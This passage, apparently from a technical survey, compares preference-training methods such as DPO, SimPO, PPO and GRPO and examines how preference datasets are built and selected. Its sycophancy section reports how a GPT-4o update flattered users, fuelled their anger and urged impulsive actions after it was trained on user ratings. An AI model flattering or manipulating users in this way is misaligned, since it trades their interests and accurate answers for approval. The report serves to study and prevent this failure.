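usually with KL penalties that keep both players near a reference model. In the example without penalties, the solution is to produce C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. No opponent can beat this mixture more than half the time. The guarantee concerns average win rates, though, and a person who dislikes C will still see it in most answers.

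Such a method needs a judge that compares two outputs directly, often a preference model that reads both and returns a win probability. It also needs fresh outputs, because it compares the generator's outputs with each other or with those of an earlier version. A typical training step samples several answers to a prompt, estimates how often each one beats the others, and makes the frequent winners more probable.

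There is little controlled evidence that this helps. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested one such self-play method, SPPO, on school mathematics. SPPO scored 52.6% and DPO scored 49.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mathematics problems with one correct answer are also poorly suited to studying circular preferences.

### The ranking of losses under equal tuning

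Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO. Fan and colleagues compared several losses on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own. These are win rates in percent, adjusted for length:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, pairs from a stronger reward model | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 48.7 |
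| DPO | 40.2 | 51.9 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| KTO | 38.3 | 41.4 | 19.4 | 61.7 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 36.5 | 24.0 | 56.2 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |

SimPO leads this group in every column, but without the length adjustment, DPO matches or slightly beats it on every model except Mistral. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations, SimPO never beats DPO by more than a rounding error.

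The order reversed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), in which another team trained a different model, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models. The team tuned SimPO by trying four combinations of β and γ, several learning rates and two dataset sizes. SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4. Most of the gap came from AlpacaEval 2, on which SimPO had led in the other comparison. DPO scored 36.1 on it and SimPO scored 28.4.

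The best evidence on many methods tuned equally comes from *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025). It tested 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the same compute budget for each and three values tried for each of three settings. A larger Gemma model then compared the trained models' outputs with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. On Reddit summaries, DPO and IPO each won 69% of the time and KTO won 57%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO won 69%, KTO 59% and IPO only 51%.

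With 200 prompts, each of these rates is uncertain by six or seven points either way, and the researchers estimated the judge's accuracy at only 70%. The 18-point gap between DPO and IPO on the second dataset is still too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. The version of DPO in this study used new preferences collected during training, so its results don't apply directly to the usual version, which uses a fixed dataset.

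Li tested the most losses, comparing DPO with 19 alternatives. The study used each loss to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times, on pairs made from the model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO, which scored 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, and only SimPO, the lowest at 38.2%, differed significantly from DPO.

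The result is weaker than it sounds because Li's test would usually miss a real improvement of three or four points. Each method had five runs, scores varied by around two points from run to run, and Li used a strict threshold to allow for the 19 comparisons.

SimPO probably came last more because of its settings than because of its loss. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Delta Learning tried values of β from 2 to 10. With Li's settings, a pair meets the margin only if the chosen output's tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as the rejected output's. Almost no pair does, so pairs already in the right order still contribute almost as much to the gradient as the rest.

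When Li moved to a 7-billion-parameter model with the same settings, SimPO scored highest at 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. The two-point gap between SimPO and DPO is within the noise for a test of 1,319 problems. SimPO's lead over SFT seems to be mostly a matter of format, since SimPO scores about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3% under a looser rule for finding the final number in the text.

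*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compares IPO, KTO and ORPO with DPO on two tasks of generating Amazon reviews. The three methods did not consistently beat DPO, and in several cases they did noticeably worse on measures of word overlap.

The published rankings of these methods don't hold when the model, dataset or tuning budget changes. A developer with ordinary preference pairs loses little by starting with DPO. The kind of data available is a better reason than the rankings to choose another method. KTO suits single ratings, and IPO is worth trying when raters agree on nearly every pair.

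### Reward models with PPO or GRPO

After fitting a reward model, the two-stage method repeatedly samples outputs from the current generator and scores them. It subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, from each score to get the output's advantage. The update then makes the tokens of an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The KL penalty is either subtracted from the score or added to the loss. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

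PPO trains a further network, the critic, to predict from the prompt and the tokens so far what the final score will be. This gives an advantage A for each token. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the generator. Let ρ be a token's probability under the generator being updated, divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

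where clip keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is often 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage started with a probability of 0.10, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.12. The next batch starts from the new probabilities.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

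If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. In the standard version, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update uses the same clipping as PPO. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the advantages, so the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores has no effect here, as in DPO. PPO's critic has to learn that zero point for each prompt.

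With a group of two answers, the better one always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so the update looks much like a DPO update on one pair. The main difference is that the answers are newly sampled and the reward model's scores determine which is better.

The extra machinery takes more computation. PPO normally uses four networks (generator, reference model, reward model and critic) and GRPO three, while DPO needs two and SimPO one. Sampling also takes time. In Li's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO took about six times as long as SFT. It was also sensitive to details of the loss. A version that clipped token by token reached 58.0% on GSM8K, one that worked with whole answers reached 39.6%, and a third collapsed to 5.2%. Most differences between DPO and its relatives were far smaller.

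### Direct against two-stage training

Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, an older newsletter post about a 13-billion-parameter model, reports a modest gain from the second stage, in which switching to PPO on the same data raised the average score by 1.2 points. A much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, then improved some benchmarks but not others. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar summary of later work, stating that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks if carefully tuned.

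Spangher and colleagues found that PPO did much worse than DPO and GRPO. PPO beat the SFT model 58% of the time on summaries and 59% on dialogue, compared with 69% on both for their version of DPO, and 75% and 68% for GRPO. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, did as well as DPO when they added a simple baseline. Because their DPO also learned from fresh outputs, the comparison is better evidence about PPO than about the two-stage route. If a reward model and fresh samples do offer an advantage, a developer apparently doesn't need PPO to get it.

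Swamy and colleagues ran a cleaner test by using the DPO loss for both routes. They trained Pythia models on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the direct route, they applied DPO to those comparisons. For the two-stage route, they fitted a reward model to them, starting from the same SFT model, and sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the generator. The reward model ranked the samples, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO.

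GPT-4o preferred the summaries from two-stage training. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the number of human comparisons. Without new human judgments, a round of two-stage training also improved a model that had already finished direct DPO. A second pass over the original pairs was less effective.

### Why the detour can help

The result is puzzling because the new pairs contain no new evidence about what people want. All of the reward model's information about preferences comes from the original comparisons, and sampling and scoring more summaries can't add to it. In the ideal case, both methods should also produce the same generator. Swamy and colleagues proved this for reward models and generators that can express exactly the same reward functions.

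They then tested several explanations for the two-stage route's advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the extra samples weren't simply making optimization easier. The two-stage route still improved on DPO when all the comparisons came from one model, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on reward models being better at using comparisons from many different sources. Both routes used the same penalty for leaving the reference model, so that can't be the reason either.

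Their preferred explanation is that judging is often simpler than generating. In a maze, for example, checking a path only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks for a generator that scores well under it. DPO has to find the generator directly among a much larger set of candidates. With unlimited comparisons, the advantage of training a reward model first should disappear.

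This explanation predicts that the two-stage route should gain nothing where judging is as hard as generating. The researchers tried two such cases:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, generating is nearly as simple as judging. The two-stage route improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **Summaries scored by ROUGE-L.** This metric measures the overlap with a human-written reference summary, so a judge has to know the reference, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. The two-stage route brought no improvement, although a further pass of direct DPO raised the score slightly.

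Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries leave little room for variety, and if the 25 samples are nearly alike, training on the best and worst can't improve the generator much. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new prompts, so its scores may have been too inaccurate for training on them to help.

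Other evidence in the paper is harder to explain away. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the generator, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. On held-out human comparisons, ordinary reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards. Models that scored outputs by their log-probabilities, without a reference model, fell in between.

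But reward models could be better for a different reason. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models that had the same data, loss and underlying language model. The implicit ones generalized worse, especially to unfamiliar data, and the researchers attribute this to a heavier reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens. If so, DPO might do worse than an explicit reward model even when generating is easy, because it computes the reward from token probabilities. The sparse-reward proof by Shi and colleagues supports a version of the first explanation, since in that proof a simple reward leads to complicated token probabilities. Both explanations may well be partly right.

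It seems well supported that a separate reward model often learns more from a limited set of comparisons, and that fresh samples can pass this benefit on to the generator. The evidence for the deeper explanation comes mostly from one summarization task with small models.

The argument also changes if people or another outside judge compare the fresh outputs, because those judgments contain new information. Shi and colleagues proved that DPO with such judgments can beat two-stage training from a fixed dataset when the reward model and the generator have the same limitations.

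### What openly documented models use

Developers who publish their full recipes mostly combine the two routes. For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Tülu 3, released in 2024, with SFT, then length-normalized DPO, then PPO with rewards from programs that check answers. Ai2 also tried SimPO and found it slightly worse than DPO, and the Delta Learning researchers later found the same.

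Ai2's OLMo 3, from late 2025, kept the same order of stages. Following the Delta Learning recipe, each of its preference pairs contained one answer from a large Qwen model and one from a very small one. The final stage used an algorithm based on GRPO, in which programs checked mathematics and code and a language model judged open-ended chat. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2025, used anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO that gives more control over whether the chosen output becomes more probable. In Li's test, that loss did about as well as DPO.

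DeepSeek-R1 (2025) used GRPO instead of DPO. Most of its training rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, but the final round also used reward models trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

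## Where preference pairs come from and which ones help

Better preference pairs can improve a generator more than a better loss does. Fan and colleagues found that building the pairs with a stronger reward model helped Llama 3 8B about three times as much as switching from DPO to SimPO.

### Who judges

The judge may be a paid annotator, a user of the product, a reward model or a prompted AI model. Paid annotators often disagree even when they follow written guidelines, as the InstructGPT contractors did. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a framework for generating preference data automatically, people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, compared with the more usual 60–75%.

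People also sometimes change their answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Where the original preference had been slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The sample is small, but it suggests a limit on how accurately a person's choices can be predicted. If a person's two answers are independent and have the same probabilities both times, a repeat rate of 68% means that even a perfect predictor would get at most 80% of that person's choices right.

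Prompted AI models are much cheaper than people for judging outputs. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using GPT-4o to score outputs for Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts cost about $10,000, or under four cents per prompt. At one minute per prompt, a person would need about 4,500 hours. A trained reward model is cheaper still, but it inherits the tastes and mistakes reflected in the comparisons it learned from.

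In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time and with people up to 90% of the time. Other estimates of agreement with people are much lower, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* cites one of about 65% between GPT-4 and human annotators. Models with similar training can share the same biases, so high agreement between AI judges isn't evidence that they are right.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate data for reward models, measured how closely several labelling methods agreed with human-verified labels. The table shows the results separately for objective tasks, where a judge can check the answer, and subjective ones.

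| Who labelled the pairs | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI model guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

People alone do much better than the AI model alone on matters of taste. On objective tasks, an AI model with human guidance does better than people alone, who may lack the time or knowledge to check a fact. The benchmark is a set of human decisions, so the table measures closeness to one team's standard.

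Human and AI judges each have their own biases. People tend to favor longer answers, a problem discussed in the next section. An AI judge's verdict can depend on how its instructions are worded. For example, GPT-4's preference between DPO and PPO summaries reversed when the prompt asked for concision.

Some recorded choices may not be preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the labels depend heavily on which annotators are kept. We can't judge from the flips alone which set of labels is better, since people who waver on hard questions may have a reason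 to.

### What one verdict leaves out

A standard preference pair leaves out the reasons for a choice, how strongly the judge felt, and whether anyone else would have chosen differently. Some datasets do collect information on strength of preference and disagreement. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each with four annotators who marked their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each output from 1 to 5.

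In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotators' labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators took opposite sides, with at least one expressing more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of these disputed pairs to find the cause. Length and level of detail contributed to about 40% of the disputes. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one reply had 356 words and the other 53. Ambiguous requests accounted for about a fifth. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program), one reply described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Factual errors and broken outputs appeared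 in 14% of MultiPref's disputes and 24% of HelpSteer2's, so in most disputes neither side had made a mistake.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. If the dataset keeps every verdict, a Bradley-Terry model with a single score per answer puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every judge is torn and picks A 60% of the time, or 60% of judges always pick A and the rest always pick B. It also doesn't depend on how strongly the judges prefer one answer. If each person who prefers A gains one point from getting A instead of B, and each person who prefers B loses three, then B is better by 60 points in total over 100 people, but A still has the higher score.

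Training on that score can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose 60% of judgments favor A over B, and the reference model produces the two equally often. With β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58, so the generator gives A 98% of the time. It would give A 60% of the time only at β = 1. Developers often take a majority vote before training, which removes the 40% favoring B from the data entirely.

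Real reward models behave much like this. On HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict annotators' aggregated scores. Its scores for the two outputs differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when annotators significantly preferred opposite outputs, and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. Training on every annotator's label instead of the aggregate made the reward models less confident on all types of pairs, but they still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each output distinguished them better.

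Prompted AI judges also consistently pick a winner on requests where people disagree. This penalizes a generator for asking what an ambiguous request means or for declining an unsafe one.

### Sycophancy: when people approve of worse answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A judge who enjoys agreement will choose the sycophantic output, and training on that choice will make the model more sycophantic. The risk is greatest when users judge responses to their own opinions, as they can with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product.

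OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened to ChatGPT. The company finished releasing a GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory, so it doesn't show that the ratings were the main cause.

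Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said that it will block a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

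Users had approved of a model that served them worse, and more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also raises the difficulty from the 60–40 example. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

### Building a dataset

A developer starts with requests, preferably ones that resemble what real users will ask, and samples several outputs for each from one or more models. A judge then scores or ranks the outputs, and the developer picks two as a pair and filters out unreliable cases.

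For Tülu 3, Ai2 took 271,000 prompts and generated answers with a pool of models, some with around 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen output and a lower-scoring one the rejected output. Filtering can remove a substantial share of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 human judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which makes the data cleaner but hides the disputes described above.

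Judges can express a preference only about ways in which the sampled replies differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the sampled replies are secular, comparing them cannot show which kind a person prefers.

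Researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests with four replies each, three of them written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four sampled replies contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't reliably add variety in values.

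The researchers got better results by simply asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and models trained on such sets learned all the tested values better. One model with this instruction gave more useful candidates than ordinary sampling from 21 models. The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons, 44% of which include the annotator's written reasons. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so researchers can see how opinions differ.

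### The chosen output and the gap

Pairing the best and worst of several samples gives developers both excellent chosen outputs and a wide gap between chosen and rejected ones, so the method's success doesn't show which of the two they should look for.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They used the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has answers from several models. A reward model ranked five answers per prompt. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, better chosen answers raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer moved the rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

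In the first of these tests, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widened as the chosen answer improved. The researchers therefore ran another experiment that kept the gap roughly constant, and improving the chosen answers still added 7 to 9 points. When they kept the chosen answers identical and widened the gap by swapping the rejected ones, scores rose by only about one point. The effect on other benchmarks was smaller, at most about three points on school mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

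They also derived a formula for what DPO learns from such data. If chosen and rejected outputs are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the generator that minimizes the loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β).

The ratio hardly changes if a developer swaps one kind of bad answer for another that also never appears among the chosen outputs. That helps explain why the choice of rejected answer mattered so little.

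Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen outputs limits what DPO can achieve. Their formula supports this when β = 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, because the trained generator then reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs, π_w, exactly. At the smaller values of β normally used, the generator can go well beyond the chosen outputs in whatever way they differ from the rejected ones. Suppose polite answers make up 60% of the chosen outputs and 40% of the rejected ones, and the reference model is polite 40% of the time. At β = 1, the trained generator is polite 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal generator is polite more than 99.9% of the time.

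### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* demonstrates this overshoot with bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with a three-heading chosen answer and a two-heading rejected answer raised it to 81. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

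The same principle works for quality as well as for the number of headings. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the chosen answers in the remaining pairs lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on those pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

One team's main experiment used no judge to label preference pairs. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer, assuming that the bigger model is usually better. GPT-4o's judgments matched this rule on 80.5% of the pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the average of Tülu 3's SFT model over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Ai2's original preference data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o's scores, raised it to 63.0. Training on the small models'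 pairs after GPT-4o relabeled them gave 62.9, so the cheaper labels did not lower the average here.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average gap between the two models' answers widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left the trained model worse than it was before training. The researchers suspect that both answers were far better than anything the model being trained would have written, so making the rejected answer less likely suppressed good behavior.

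These results seem to contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who started from the same SFT model, but both could hold if the quality of the chosen answers matters mainly below a threshold. In the Qwen experiments, quality mattered until the chosen answers were about as good as the model's own, and very little after that. When they were much worse, as when a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote them, the average reached only 59.3. The lower tiers in Pan and colleagues' experiments may have been below this threshold, but this is a guess because the two teams measured quality with different judges. Until someone tests it directly, a sensible target is a chosen answer that is at least as good as what the model already writes and clearly better than the rejected one.

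### Choosing prompts and pairs

A model can learn little from some prompts, such as a question about whether it is an AI assistant, because it gives nearly the same answer every time and any preference between two such answers is weak. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure how strong the preferences are for a prompt before anyone labels the outputs. They sample five answers, score them with an existing reward model and compute the Bradley-Terry win probability p for every pair. The preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)². It is 0 if every comparison is a toss-up, 0.16 if every comparison comes out 90–10, and at most 0.25.

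A prompt's preference variance is high when a single reward model gives widely different scores to a generator's answers. Despite the name, it doesn't measure disagreement between people. Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt's DPO gradient can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so training on a low-variance prompt can change the model only a little. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so training on a high-variance prompt may still not improve it.

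In the paper's best-known result, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance improved it more than training on the full dataset. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.8% to 34.3% with the subset, compared with 32.5% with the full dataset. On Arena-Hard, it scored 30.3% with the subset and 28.8% with the full dataset. The paper calls these labels human, but UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4.

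That comparison doesn't include a random 10% as a control. The full-data run reached its best win rate about two-thirds of the way through and then stopped improving, so part of the advantage may come from training less. A fairer test compared the top half of the prompts with a random half, with pairs labeled by the reward model. The top half won in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Selecting prompts by preference variance seems to help, but only modestly. It saves labels rather than computation, since someone has to sample and score answers to every prompt first.

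A pair's value may depend on the model that learns from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much a training step on each pair would reduce the loss on a validation set. They then continued training small Qwen and Llama models on pairs with low, medium or high estimates. Training on the low group harmed the models, while training on the medium group improved them steadily. Surprisingly, training on the high group led to overfitting, as margins kept growing on a few pairs and shrank on many others.

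Exact estimates for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a 1-billion-parameter model. The team replaced them with two measures that took five minutes. One is each pair's implicit reward margin, and the other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. They kept pairs in the middle range on both measures.

Llama 3.1 8B trained on a selected 64% of the preference pairs beat its SFT version in 84.0% of an AI judge's comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts. Its win rate was 77.6% after training on all the pairs and 74.8% after training on a random 64%. Training on only the discarded pairs gave a win rate of 64.3%, so they still helped, but less. The selected sets overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families.

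Filtering by GPT-4's scores, a common shortcut, helped Llama but not always Qwen3 8B. It lowered Qwen's win rate from 62.1% to 52.2% on the 80 questions of Vicuna-Bench and made no difference on AlpacaEval. Eighty questions are too few to prove that the filter does harm, but the drop is reason enough for developers to test a filter on the model they are training.

### Offline, on-policy and iterative data

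Offline data is a fixed set of pairs collected before training, usually from other models' outputs. For on-policy data, the developer samples outputs from the model being trained and has a judge compare them. Iterative training does this in rounds. In the usual loop, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the developer runs DPO with the current model as the reference, samples new outputs from the resulting model, builds new pairs from them and repeats.

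There are strong theoretical reasons to use on-policy pairs. With new samples, the judge can catch flaws that don't appear in the fixed pairs and that DPO would otherwise leave largely uncorrected. Updating the reference model each round also lets the generator produce good outputs that the original reference model almost never produced.

Sun and colleagues put this to the test with two rounds of DPO, each on either UltraFeedback's fixed answers or the model's own. A small preference model called PairRM judged all the pairs, so only the source of the answers differed. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, as Sun and colleagues report them:

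| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 did better with on-policy pairs every time. Zephyr did best with fixed pairs followed by on-policy pairs, and scored 14 points lower with two rounds of on-policy pairs. Phi-2 did slightly better with fixed pairs throughout, though its changes were small enough to be partly noise.

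The researchers explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first, the model rarely produces a good answer, so comparing its own outputs teaches it little, and it needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it has roughly learned the judge's preferences, it gains more from high-quality outputs. To check this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 answers produced a gain of 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round after UltraFeedback, the gains were 8.6 points from the Llama 3 answers, 3.0 from more UltraFeedback, and 12.5 from Zephyr's own outputs. Something besides variety and quality therefore also favors on-policy pairs in the second round.

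They propose switching to on-policy pairs when the model's own outputs win most comparisons against those in the fixed dataset. For each prompt, the judge compares two outputs from each source. At the start, Llama 3's outputs won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the results in the table. After a round of training on fixed pairs, Zephyr's outputs won 66%. The test failed once, when Zephyr's outputs won 58% after a first round of training on its own outputs, but fixed pairs still improved it more.

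One finding is that chosen outputs should be at least as good as what the model already writes. In an on-policy pair, the chosen output is only the better of the model's own attempts, so on-policy pairs suit a model that can already match the quality of a fixed dataset, provided the judge is reliable on its outputs. Fixed pairs suit a weaker model, or a developer who has good answers from stronger models but no judge available during training.

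Developers can also mix the model's own answers with answers from other sources. Pan and colleagues replaced some of the rejected answers with the model's own. When the chosen answers were high-quality, replacing 10% of the rejected ones raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% did no better. When the chosen answers were low-quality, the gain was only about two points.

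Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, decide for each prompt whether to sample a new preference pair. A small network assigns the prompt's fixed pair a weight w between 0 and 1, based on how well the generator already orders that pair. With probability 1 − w, the generator writes new answers to the prompt and a reward model picks a new pair. The loss weights the fixed pair by w and the new one by 1 − w. The method needed 42% fewer new judgments than sampling for every prompt, and it beat the purely offline and purely online methods in their tests.

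### How many pairs

Public datasets for language models mostly contain between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand items.

| Dataset | Size | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 pairs | Four annotators per pair |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 pairs | Three to five annotators per pair |
| WebGPT | 20,000 comparisons | People |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | 33,000 conversations | Users of a public website |
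| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 |
| Reddit summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Contractors |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Over 160,000 comparisons | People |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | People in five countries |
| Tülu 3 8B | 271,000 prompts | GPT-4o |

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also uses PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of 77,000 pairs that the makers of the Skywork reward models selected from public data. PKU-SafeRLHF has 83,000 entries with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

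A preference dataset can be useful with only a few thousand prompts. Training on the top tenth of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 prompts, raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's win rate by nearly ten points. Pan and colleagues gained eight points on the same benchmark with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of volunteers' conversations. Both models had already been through SFT. Training on the Open Assistant 2 prompts also lowered the model's score for following precise instructions by about two points, while the larger UltraFeedback set raised it by three.

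## How training on pairs goes wrong

The DPO loss can fall steadily while the generator gets worse. The loss measures only the difference between the two outputs in each pair in the dataset, which leaves much of the generator's behavior unconstrained.

### When the chosen output becomes less probable

In the earlier worked example, the loss would also have been 0.554 if the update had lowered the chosen output's log-probability from −42 to −45 and the rejected one's from −44 to −50. The margin is the same, but the chosen output is about 20 times less probable than before training.

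During training, the average log-probability of the chosen outputs can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to outputs that are just as good and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

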